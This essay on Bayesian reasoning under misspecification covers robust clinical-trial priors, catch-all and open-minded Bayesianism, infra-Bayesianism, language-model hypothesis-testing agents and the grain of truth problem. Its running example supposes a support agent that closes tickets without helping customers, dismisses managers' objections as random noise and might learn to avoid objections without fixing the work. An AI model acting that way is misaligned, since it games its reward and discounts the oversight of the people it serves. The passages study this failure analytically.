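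The survey can't show that capping caused the better scores, since makers who add a cap may be more careful in other ways. But a cap could plausibly help because bots sometimes misread questions. Bot makers described bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and forecast near-certainty, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units. A bot that misreads a question can be badly wrong even if it reasons well, so its confidence should be limited by how often it misreads questions, however strong the evidence it found.

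### Robust priors in clinical trials

A trial of a new drug usually compares it with a control treatment, such as a placebo, that earlier trials have tested. Statisticians can turn those earlier results into a prior for the control group and recruit fewer patients for it. But the earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse general care. In 2014, Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed mixing the historical prior with a vague component to guard against such differences, and called the result a robust prior.

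Suppose the historical prior predicts that 25% of control patients will improve and carries as much information as 40 patients. The vague component spreads its probability evenly over all rates and starts with a weight of 10%. The new trial has 20 control patients. If 5 improve, the vague component's weight falls to 3% and the estimate stays at 25%. If 12 improve, its weight rises to 57% and the estimate becomes 49%, compared with 37% from the historical prior alone and 60% from the new patients alone.

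This protection reduces the effective sample size when the historical data and the new controls disagree. The statisticians recruited only 20 controls because they expected the historical data to be equivalent to another 40. Losing much of that information may leave the trial too small to reach a conclusion.

Weights of 10% to 50% for the vague component are common, far above the 1% that Metaculus adds. One would expect this if the best reserve is the real chance of being wrong, since earlier patients quite often differ from new ones. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US drug regulator (FDA) similarly interprets the weights as the probability that each source of data applies to the new trial. The agency describes choosing these weights as the main difficulty of the method.

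Regulators worry most about false positives, or trials that succeed although the drug doesn't work. Conventional trials keep the type I error rate, which is the chance that a trial of an ineffective drug succeeds, at or below 2.5%. A trial in children that borrows results from adults can illustrate how borrowing affects this rate. In this example, the drug's effect is measured in units of the standard error of the children's trial, and the adult result is equally precise. The vague component is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%.

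| Weight of the vague component | False positives if the adult result was 2 | False positives if the adult result was 4 | Chance of success if the adult result was 2 and the true effect in children is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22% | 89% | 89% |
| 10% | 19% | 18% | 87% |
| 50% | 11% | 6% | 78% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 51% |

The reserve helps more when the adult data are very misleading than when they are mildly misleading. If the adult result was 4 and the drug does nothing for children, putting 10% weight on the vague component cuts false positives from 89% to 18%. If the adult result was 2, the same weight barely helps, because the children's results are not surprising enough to shift much weight to that component.

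Borrowing from adult data appears to greatly reduce the number of children a trial needs, but some of that reduction comes from a lower standard of proof. A conventional trial would need about 2.4 times as many children for an 87% chance of success, and 1.9 times as many for 78%. With a 50% weight and an adult result of 2, the borrowing trial succeeds whenever the effect measured in children is above 1.23. A trial that used 1.23 as its threshold without any adult data would have exactly the same error rate and chance of success. The adult data can therefore justify accepting weaker results from children, but they don't make those results more precise.

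The FDA draft partly accepts this reasoning. It recognises that the 2.5% limit may not suit trials that borrow information, and lets a sponsor and the agency agree to rely on the posterior probability directly if the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence. It keeps the conventional limit as an option mainly for trials that use Bayesian methods without borrowing. It also warns that adult results, if not discounted, would often outweigh the children's results, whatever those were. It advises sponsors to fix the prior in advance and simulate how the trial would perform if the old and new data conflicted, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new patients. The FDA already relied on borrowing in 2022, when it used an analysis that included data from an earlier trial to support its approval of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection.

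Historical Data SIG (2025), a poster from a working group of European trial statisticians, proposes replacing the worst-case type I error rate with an average over the possible differences between old and new patients, weighted by how probable each difference is. The average stays under control if those probabilities match the prior used in the analysis. Like Dawid's calibration theorem, this guarantee offers little assurance if the prior is wrong.

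The American Academy of Pediatrics has raised that concern about the American draft. It supported the guidance but wanted sponsors to justify any use of adult data case by case, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*. European regulators have not yet taken a position. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists robust priors among the topics to cover and raises the question of what should replace type I error control when a trial borrows data. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

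## Hypotheses the agent never listed

A developer can reserve probability only for hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If neither the agent nor its developers imagined the truth, it lies outside the agent's hypothesis class, which statisticians call misspecification. A misspecified agent usually becomes confident of whichever hypothesis on its list is least wrong.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

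*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth eventually puts nearly all its probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits lost per observation. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for models that no finite list of numbers can describe.

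Suppose the customer-support agent takes it for granted that its reward function is right, so its only question about the managers is how often they object by mistake. It considers two error rates, η = 10% and η = 50%, and starts with even odds. In fact the reward function is wrong. Managers object to nine in ten of the tickets the agent closes without helping anybody and to one in ten of the others, which comes to 40% of its actions overall. An objection is five times as probable if η is 50%, and silence is 1.8 times as probable if η is 10%, so the average evidence for 50% per action is

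0.4 × log₂ 5 − 0.6 × log₂ 1.8 = 0.42 bits

After a hundred actions, the odds in favor of the 50% hypothesis are typically about four trillion to one. The agent is almost certain that managers object at random and that their objections carry no information about its work. Its forecasts are no better than coin tosses, with a log loss of 1 bit per action, while an agent that knew what the managers cared about would have a log loss of only 0.47 bits. The posterior compares the listed hypotheses only with one another, so a high posterior doesn't show that the leading one predicts well.

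When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* considers a fair coin and an agent that is sure the coin is biased. If the agent allows only 60% heads or 40% heads, each head adds 0.58 bits of evidence for the first hypothesis and each tail adds 0.58 bits for the second, so the log-odds wander up and down without limit. After 100 tosses, there is a 27% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two biases. That chance rises to 91% after 10,000 tosses and 99% after a million. The agent will also keep switching between the two, however sure it becomes. Berk had already given an example in which the posterior does not converge.

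An agent's actions can also change which hypothesis is closest, because they affect what it observes. If the support agent responds to its new belief by closing even more tickets early, objections become more common and its estimate of η has to change again. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such agents and note that the agents' actions sometimes fail to converge.

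Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some non-Bayesian update rules can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is wrong.

### A hypothesis for everything else

Abner Shimony, one of the philosophers who had argued for regularity, later suggested that an agent should work with a short list of seriously proposed hypotheses and put the rest of its probability on a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of them is true. This seems the most direct way to reserve probability for hypotheses the agent hasn't listed.

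But the catch-all, "something else", makes no predictions, so the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update its probability. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 1% and the evidence had a probability of one in a million under the listed hypotheses together. If the evidence was equally unlikely under the catch-all, the catch-all stays at 1%. If the evidence was impossible under it, the catch-all falls to zero, and if the evidence was certain, the catch-all rises to 99.99%. Some unlisted theory fits each of these cases, so the agent has no reason to prefer one answer.

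A developer could supply the missing forecast, for example by having the catch-all give every outcome an equal chance. The catch-all would then be an ordinary contaminant. This wouldn't help the support agent, because it already believes that objections are a coin toss.

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn tried leaving the catch-all's prior and its forecasts as algebraic symbols, which then also appear in the posterior of every listed hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, object that the symbols' meaning is unclear. If the prior is a definite but unknown number, it limits how much probability later hypotheses can take from the catch-all, but if it has no definite value, there may be no limit.

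### Adding hypotheses along the way

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, the agent can add a hypothesis to its class whenever somebody thinks of one. In the simplest version, the agent gives the new hypothesis any probability p it chooses and multiplies the probability of every older hypothesis by 1 − p, so the odds between the older hypotheses stay the same.

Economists call this preservation of the old odds "reverse Bayesianism". *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events (2025)* reports an experiment on whether people follow it. Participants did not systematically depart from it when parts of the old world remained after the surprise, but they eventually abandoned their old model when a complete change of regime was possible.

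Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded agent keeps the ordinary Bayesian guarantee that, once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent will learn to predict the truth. It does if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because from then on the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. But nobody can know when the true hypothesis has been found, so nobody can say when the people or programs generating hypotheses should stop.

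The guarantee fails if false hypotheses keep arriving. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has that hypothesis. Somebody keeps proposing new theories that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives each one a probability of 20%. Its forecast of tails returns to at least 20% every time, so it never settles at the correct 10%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that taking the priors of all new hypotheses from a limited reserve, such as the catch-all's 1%, isn't enough to fix the problem. In their counterexample, the coin is fair and the agent has the fair-coin hypothesis. The first new hypothesis gets half of the reserve, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, so the reserve never runs out. But whoever proposes each hypothesis has seen all the tosses so far and builds it to give those tosses a probability of 1. The hypothesis then makes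 a biased prediction about the next toss.

The tenth newcomer has a prior of about one in 100,000. Suppose it arrives 18 tosses after the ninth, and every other hypothesis gave each of those tosses a probability of one half. The newcomer fits all 18 tosses perfectly, which multiplies its odds by at least 262,144 and gives it a posterior of at least 72% on arrival. If it gives the next toss a 90% probability of heads, the agent's forecast of heads for a fair coin jumps from 50% to at least 79%. The eleventh newcomer has half the prior, but a perfect fit to just one more toss is enough to cause the same jump.

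The failure is surprising because the fair-coin hypothesis keeps its positive prior throughout. Log loss helps explain it, since each of these takeovers adds an average of at least 0.29 bits to the agent's loss compared with forecasting one half, and there is no limit to how many can happen. In a real Bayesian mixture, the total extra loss would have a fixed limit. The open-minded agent isn't such a mixture, because it credits each new theory for predicting tosses that the agent had to forecast without it.

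Sterkenburg and de Heide's own version therefore gives new hypotheses no credit for fitting old evidence. The agent treats each one as having predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior. The tenth newcomer then moves the forecast only from 50% to about 50.0004%. With a 1% reserve, all the newcomers together can add at most 0.0145 bits to the agent's total log loss, the same limit as for a plain reserve.

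They prove that, once somebody proposes the true hypothesis, this agent's forecast of the next outcome converges to the true probability with probability one. This holds for any rule that determines which hypotheses arrive and how much of the reserve each gets, even if the rule depends on the data. They conjecture that the agent's forecasts of the distant future also converge.

The drawback is that the agent can credit a new hypothesis only for evidence that arrives after it is suggested, however well it explains earlier evidence. Suppose that after a hundred actions somebody suggests to the support agent that managers object when a customer's problem is unsolved. This would explain the past objections better than "they object at random" by about 53 bits, but the agent ignores that advantage. If it gives the suggestion a probability of 0.1%, it needs about 19 more actions to reach even odds.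 This delay is acceptable for an agent that can keep observing, but not when the old evidence came from an event that will never happen again. The method also doesn't specify who proposes new hypotheses or when the agent should start looking for one.

### Replacing the prior after a surprise

An agent could start looking when something happens that its current beliefs made very improbable. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, turns this idea into a rule. The agent has several possible priors, a second-order distribution that ranks them by plausibility, and a threshold t. It then proceeds as follows:

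1. It starts with the most plausible prior and ignores the others.
2. If it learns something to which this prior gave a probability above t, it updates the prior by Bayes' rule.
3. Otherwise it goes back to the second-order distribution, updates that by Bayes' rule, and adopts whichever prior now ranks highest, updated on the news.

Ortoleva's example is an investor surprised by a financial crash. To add some numbers, suppose she gives 90% plausibility to a "calm" model, in which a crash has a 1% chance each year, and 10% to a "turbulent" model, in which the chance is 20%. She starts by using only the calm model, and reconsiders if something happens that had less than a 5% chance under it. When a crash happens, she multiplies each model's plausibility by the chance of a crash under that model. This gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the calm model and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the turbulent one, so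 she switches completely to the turbulent model and forecasts a 20% chance of another crash next year. A Bayesian who averaged the two models throughout would have raised the forecast from 2.9% to 14%.

The rule also works for events that had probability zero under the current prior, where Bayes' rule is undefined, but only if another prior on the list gave the event a positive probability.

The investor loses dynamic consistency. When a dynamically consistent agent learns that A is true, it does not change its ranking of two options that differ only if A is true. Ortoleva proves that agents who follow his rule are dynamically consistent exactly when they can be described with a threshold of zero. If the threshold affects how the investor reacts to possible events, she will sometimes abandon a plan when the situation she made it for arises.

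A trader can profit from this. Before the first crash, the investor thinks a second would have only a 1% chance of following it, so she sells the trader, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if it does. The sale is cancelled if the first crash never comes. If it does come, she changes models, decides the ticket is worth $20, and buys it back at that price, losing $19. The trader also offers her a side bet that pays her $18.81 if the first crash comes and costs her 19 cents if it doesn't, which she considers fair because she gives the first crash a 1% chance. With both bets in place, she loses 19 cents whether or not the first crash comes.

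The loss is small because she thought a change of model unlikely. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves that, in general, the guaranteed loss a trader can impose on an agent is at most the probability the agent initially gave to ever departing from Bayes' rule, multiplied by the most it wagers along any course of events. An agent that expects to replace its model only one time in a thousand therefore gives up very little consistency. Weinstein compares the strict Bayesian to a chess player who must choose a complete strategy before the first move.

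Weinstein also points out that a low threshold does not make changes of model rare. Every exact sequence of a hundred fair tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an agent that tested its model against the exact sequence would reject the model every time. For false alarms to be rare, the outcomes that trigger them must have a small total probability. He also objects that Ortoleva's axioms allow so much freedom in choosing the second-order distribution that they hardly restrict how the agent forms its beliefs.

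A more basic limitation for an agent with missing hypotheses is that Ortoleva's rule lets it switch only to a prior already in its second-order distribution, so it can return to a theory it had set aside but can't add a new one. Weinstein lets the agent adopt any new belief, but his theorem limits only how much the agent can lose by changing its belief and doesn't help it choose a good one.

Not every test will reveal the agent's error. Suppose the support agent, now sure that η is 50%, reviews its actions on 40 tickets. Managers objected to 13 of the 15 tickets it closed without helping anybody and to 3 of the other 25, for a total of 16 objections. If the agent were right, a total of 16 or fewer would occur 13% of the time, so a test of the total would not reveal the error. If the agent split the tickets by whether the customer's problem was solved, it would calculate that a pattern at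 least this lopsided had about a one in 3.5 million chance of occurring. But an agent that never considered that managers might care whether the problem was solved has little reason to split the tickets that way.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, tries to reduce the problem of a missing true hypothesis by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real process is anywhere in the set. It can therefore describe one regularity and leave everything else unspecified.

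Suppose every second symbol in a sequence is 0, and the symbols in between come from a process too complicated for the agent to represent. The agent has no true complete hypothesis, but it has a true partial one, that every second symbol is 0. Before each symbol, the agent may bet $1 at even odds or sit out. The infra-Bayesian agent values each plan by its expected winnings under the worst distribution consistent with the partial hypothesis. Its best plan is to bet $1 on 0 before every second symbol and otherwise sit out, which earns $500 over a thousand symbols whatever the complicated process does. If the symbols in between are all 1, an agent that considers only biased coins sees half zeros and half ones and finds no bet worth making.

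Ortoleva cites a result by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider that an agent which updates each distribution in a set separately, and then prepares for the worst, can violate dynamic consistency, meaning that its later choices can depart from the plan that looked best at the start. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by also keeping track of the probability each distribution gave to what has happened, and the expected reward under it in the cases that did not happen.

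An agent can also be unsure which of several partial hypotheses is true. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy studied how fast such an agent can learn when it makes repeated decisions and each hypothesis links every decision to a set of possible distributions of outcomes. Each round, an opponent who knows the history picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis links to the agent's decision. The agent's regret is measured against the reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on this regret. The bounds don't match exactly, but they are close enough to show which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as the number of rounds raised to some power less than one. In two standard problems, their bounds improved on the best earlier ones, though they ignored how much computation the agent would need.

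In 2025, Kosoy also analysed forecasters that may name several possible answers at once. She found that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows with the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds, depending on the class of hypotheses.

These guarantees still require the class to contain a true hypothesis, though it can be a much weaker one. They are only as strong as what that hypothesis implies. The set of all distributions is always true, but its worst case is so bad that it guarantees nothing, much as the full set of contaminants left the support agent's lower limit at zero. Someone still has to list the hypothesis "managers object when the problem is unsolved", even if the rest of the managers' behaviour can be left unspecified.

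### Language models that propose their own hypotheses

Language models can supply hypotheses that their developers never wrote down, but they sometimes leave out an explanation they could have given. In *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025), language models played medical specialists in an invented case of a child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. When the researchers asked only whether an infection had caused the illness, the answers from the model playing a paediatrician were sceptical at first and had become only neutral by the fifteenth encounter. When the researchers asked first for ten possible diagnoses, the model named a relevant syndrome by the third encounter and the infection-triggered form by the fifteenth. This is a single scenario, but it suggests that asking for a list is an easy way to bring up neglected hypotheses.

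Several agent systems from 2026 are built to generate and test hypotheses. In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the language model stays fixed, and a separate store holds rules about the environment. Each rule has the form "under condition C, action A leads to result Y". The agent proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts its prediction, or when something it doesn't know would affect its next decision. It can keep rival explanations and run experiments to choose between them, after first deciding what would count for or against each.

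The agent can't use a proposed rule to make decisions until enough separate episodes, objects and tests support it. A counterexample narrows the rule to the cases its evidence still supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent stops using the rule but keeps a record of it, so later evidence can restore it. The agent retires a rule if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. They compared it with a version without learned rules and with WorldEvolver, which also revises its picture of the environment after failed predictions.

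| Model and setting | Success without learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no memory of past steps | 42.5% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no memory of past steps | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with memory | 57.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with memory | 55.2% | 72.4% | 76.9% |

EvoBelief's advantage over WorldEvolver shrinks to 4.5 points for the stronger model with memory. Its clearest success was in a simulated reactor laboratory, where the agent had to discover quantitative laws. EvoBelief completed 83% of the normal tasks and 58% of the harder ones, and none of the other methods completed any.

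*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a method that looks for errors in a single action before the agent takes it. The model first predicts what the action will achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong, and only then gathers evidence. Without that list, an agent splitting a dinner bill might confirm the total and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drafts a different action. Suspicions that it can't test in advance do not stop the action. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, BlackSwan succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best alternative. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, the figures were 81.5% and 56.3%.

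*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefWeaver, a system that helps an agent recover from mistakes in long computing tasks. It keeps a list of possible repairs and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for whether it is still worth pursuing. A failed attempt lowers the scores of that repair and related ones, but the agent can return to a repair it had dropped. Across 113 tasks, the full system scored 5.1 points higher than an agent that simply carried on.

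EvoBelief comes closest to the theory because it never lets the agent use a rule based solely on the event that prompted it. This is a cruder form of Sterkenburg and de Heide's refusal to give new hypotheses credit for old evidence. But their proof doesn't apply, because EvoBelief sets no overall limit on the influence of new rules and assigns no probabilities to past data. BeliefWeaver calculates something like a posterior, but it scores each repair separately, so the scores are not shares of a single total. None of the three systems has a catch-all hypothesis or a known bound on how long it could stay wrong.

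These methods also rely on what the agent already expects or suspects to prompt new hypotheses. A support agent that attributes every objection to a manager's prejudice, and predicts the objections well, will see few failed predictions that could prompt a new explanation. In EvoBelief, the task also sets the goal, and the hypotheses are only about how the environment responds. A support agent built this way could learn exactly which closed tickets draw objections without ever proposing that it should leave those tickets open.

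## Learning about other agents: the grain of truth problem

The customer-support agent has so far treated its managers as if their habits were fixed, but managers also learn about the agent. A manager who starts to distrust it will review more tickets, the agent will change which tickets it closes, and the manager will respond to that. To predict what the managers will do, the agent needs hypotheses about how they learn, including what they expect the agent to do. This makes it much harder to ensure that the agent's hypothesis class contains the truth.

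Game theorists study this problem in repeated games, where the same players meet in every round, see all earlier moves, and try to maximise their total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. A strategy specifies the probability of each action after every possible history of moves. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected total payoff, given what the player believes about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually follow.

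*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who know their own payoffs but not each other's strategies. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. If every prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow, the players learn to predict how the game will be played and eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. Economists call this positive probability a grain of truth.

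### Where the positive weight enters

If a player assigns any positive probability to the opponent's true strategy, the player's beliefs satisfy absolute continuity with respect to the true distribution of play. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem then implies that the player's forecasts of the rest of the game converge to the true probabilities.

The players choose best responses to their forecasts, so once those forecasts are nearly right, each player's strategy is nearly a best response to what the others are doing, which is the definition of an approximate equilibrium. The players may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. For example, a player who never defects gets no evidence about how the opponent would react to a defection.

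The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which is hard to guarantee. Each player plays a best response to its own prior, and its opponent's prior must give that response positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that class.

A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium meets the requirement but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response but has too many members for a prior to give each of them positive probability.

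### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer's example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, using typical numbers.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

The class consists of grim-trigger strategies. A player using one cooperates until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy with no chosen round, which cooperates as long as the opponent does.

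Whatever prior a player has over this class, its best response is also in the class. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect in every later round, so the player should defect too. Before that, both players have cooperated in every round, so the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and each choice gives a grim-trigger strategy.

For example, suppose each round counts for 10% less than the one before. A player is 90% sure that the opponent will defect from round 10 and gives the other 10% to the strategy with no chosen round. The player's best response is to cooperate for eight rounds and defect from the ninth.

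Two Bayesian players with priors over this class either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever, depending on their priors. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but each player gets 3 per round when both cooperate and only 1 when both defect. A grain of truth helps players predict each other, but it doesn't prevent their own suspicions from leading them to the worse equilibrium.

### How best responses escape the class

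Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat to this class breaks it. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

If the player in the example above gives the remaining 10% to tit-for-tat instead, it should still defect in round 9. It should then cooperate in round 10, because a tit-for-tat opponent would respond by cooperating in round 11. The player should defect in round 11, since the opponent probably isn't playing tit-for-tat, and return to cooperation only if the opponent cooperated in that round. This best response is neither a grim-trigger strategy nor tit-for-tat, so an opponent with the same hypothesis class has given it probability zero.

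The same thing happens in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seeing six heads in ten rounds, a player forecasts heads with probability 7/12, by Laplace's rule. If this player wins by matching, it shows heads for certain. The opponent also picks one side for certain, so the true probability of heads is either 0 or 1, and the forecast is wrong by at least 5/12.

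Each player shows heads in some rounds and tails in others, depending on the history, so neither follows the fixed-probability strategy that the other takes for granted. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, describes this as if each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other. The long-run share of heads still approaches one half for both, so someone who checked only the averages could conclude that the players had learned the equilibrium.

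Limiting the class to simple strategies doesn't help. Suppose both players consider only strategies that depend on the last five rounds. To work out which of these the opponent is using, a player has to keep counts over the whole game, so its own behaviour depends on more than five rounds and falls outside the class. A limit of fifty rounds would cause the same problem.

### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. He considered sets of strategies that are neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to fit a particular equilibrium. A neutral set has five properties:

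- It does not depend on the game's payoffs.
- It treats the players alike, and treats their actions alike apart from their names.
- If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as one that shows tails wherever the original shows heads.
- It does not shrink when a player gets more actions to choose from.
- For every strategy that randomises, it contains a deterministic one that chooses only among actions the randomising strategy might choose.

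Nachbar requires that the players can predict each other whenever both use strategies from the set, and that each player has a best response in the set. He proves that no priors satisfy both requirements if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative). In matching pennies and in rock, paper, scissors, the result holds no matter how patient the players are.

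Matching pennies shows why. For any deterministic strategy a player uses, the opponent has a strategy that beats it in every round. A player that learned to predict this opponent would see that it was going to keep losing and would do better by tossing a coin. So if the player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, those beliefs must prevent it from learning to predict that opponent. But a neutral set that contains the player's strategy also contains the one that beats it.

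Randomising doesn't avoid this problem. If a randomising strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomising strategy might take, and a neutral set contains at least one of these deterministic strategies.

Nachbar's later paper calls the strategy that defeats a player in this way its "evil twin", and extends the result to players who randomise and play nearly best responses. Both theorems show that an open-minded prior over a natural-looking class isn't enough for rational players to learn about each other, and that their priors must already be compatible to some extent before the first round. They don't show that rational players always fail to learn about each other.

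### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that neither player knows the other's exact payoffs. In their example, two people play matching pennies for an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins land. Each player knows how much they like each prize, but not how much the other player likes it. Foster and Young make no assumptions about the players' priors and do not even require the players to be Bayesian.

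Suppose first that both players care only about the current round. If one player's forecast makes heads even slightly better than tails, that player shows heads for certain. An opponent who forecasts well will expect this and choose the winning reply. But the first player should have forecast that reply and shown tails. No pair of deterministic choices is stable, so both players can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises.

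A perfectly rational player randomises only when she expects both actions to be worth exactly the same. If she forecasts heads with probability 12.7%, for example, her values for the four prizes must satisfy one exact equation. After any given number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many possible forecasts, each with its own equation. If her values were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. So with probability one neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

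The full theorem also covers patient players. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives positive probability to all actions. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. If the amounts come from a continuous distribution with a small enough range, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict and play does not come close to equilibrium. The proof is harder for patient players because they might use complicated conditional strategies. Foster and Young show that good forecasts would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact equality that has probability zero.

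By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, both players would have learned to predict each other's play if both priors had contained a grain of truth. So for almost all payoffs in these games, at least one player's prior must lack a grain of truth, whatever priors the players chose.

### Reflective oracles

Two players cannot always predict each other by running copies of each other's programs. The first player's program would start a copy of the second's, which would start a copy of the first's, and neither would ever finish. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles to avoid this problem.

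An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. In this case, the programs can also toss coins. A program may ask whether some program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may be any program, including the one asking, and may consult the oracle itself. The oracle's answers must follow these rules:

1. If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
2. If it is less than p, the answer is no.
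3. If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

Some programs run forever without producing an output. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that the output probabilities for every program sum to one.

The third rule deals with questions that would otherwise have no consistent answer. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the answer is wrong because the program never outputs 1. If the oracle always answers no, the answer is also wrong because the program always outputs 1.

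Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability r, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require the oracle always to answer yes, which is a contradiction. The opposite contradiction arises if r is greater than 1/2, so r must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

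A player can use the oracle to find any program's probabilities as precisely as it likes. It asks about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range about a thousandth wide. The player doesn't have to run the other program, which avoids the endless chain of copies.

A player can also use the oracle to choose its best action. Suppose the values of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are V₁ and V₂. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V₁ − V₂)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the player does equally well either way. In matching pennies, these ties let both players randomise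 and still be consistent with each other's forecasts.

### The solution for known games

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to give the first general solution to the grain of truth problem. Their class contains everything that a program can compute with coin tosses and a reflective oracle. It includes all ordinary computable strategies, since a program need not consult the oracle. Programs can be put in a numbered list, so a prior can give every member positive probability. For example, the simplicity prior gives a program weight 2⁻ᴷ if its shortest description is K bits long.

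The solution also requires the players' best responses to be in the class. A Bayesian player averages the forecasts of all the programs in the class, calculates the value of each action and uses the oracle to pick the best. A program with access to the oracle can do this, so the player's own strategy is in the class too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, states the result and contains the proofs for games with several agents.

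In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor (2024), found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied directly to players in a known game, but it defined a class of environments without explicitly defining a class of strategies. It also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues defined the class of strategies, supplied the proof, and extended the oracle to games with more than two actions.

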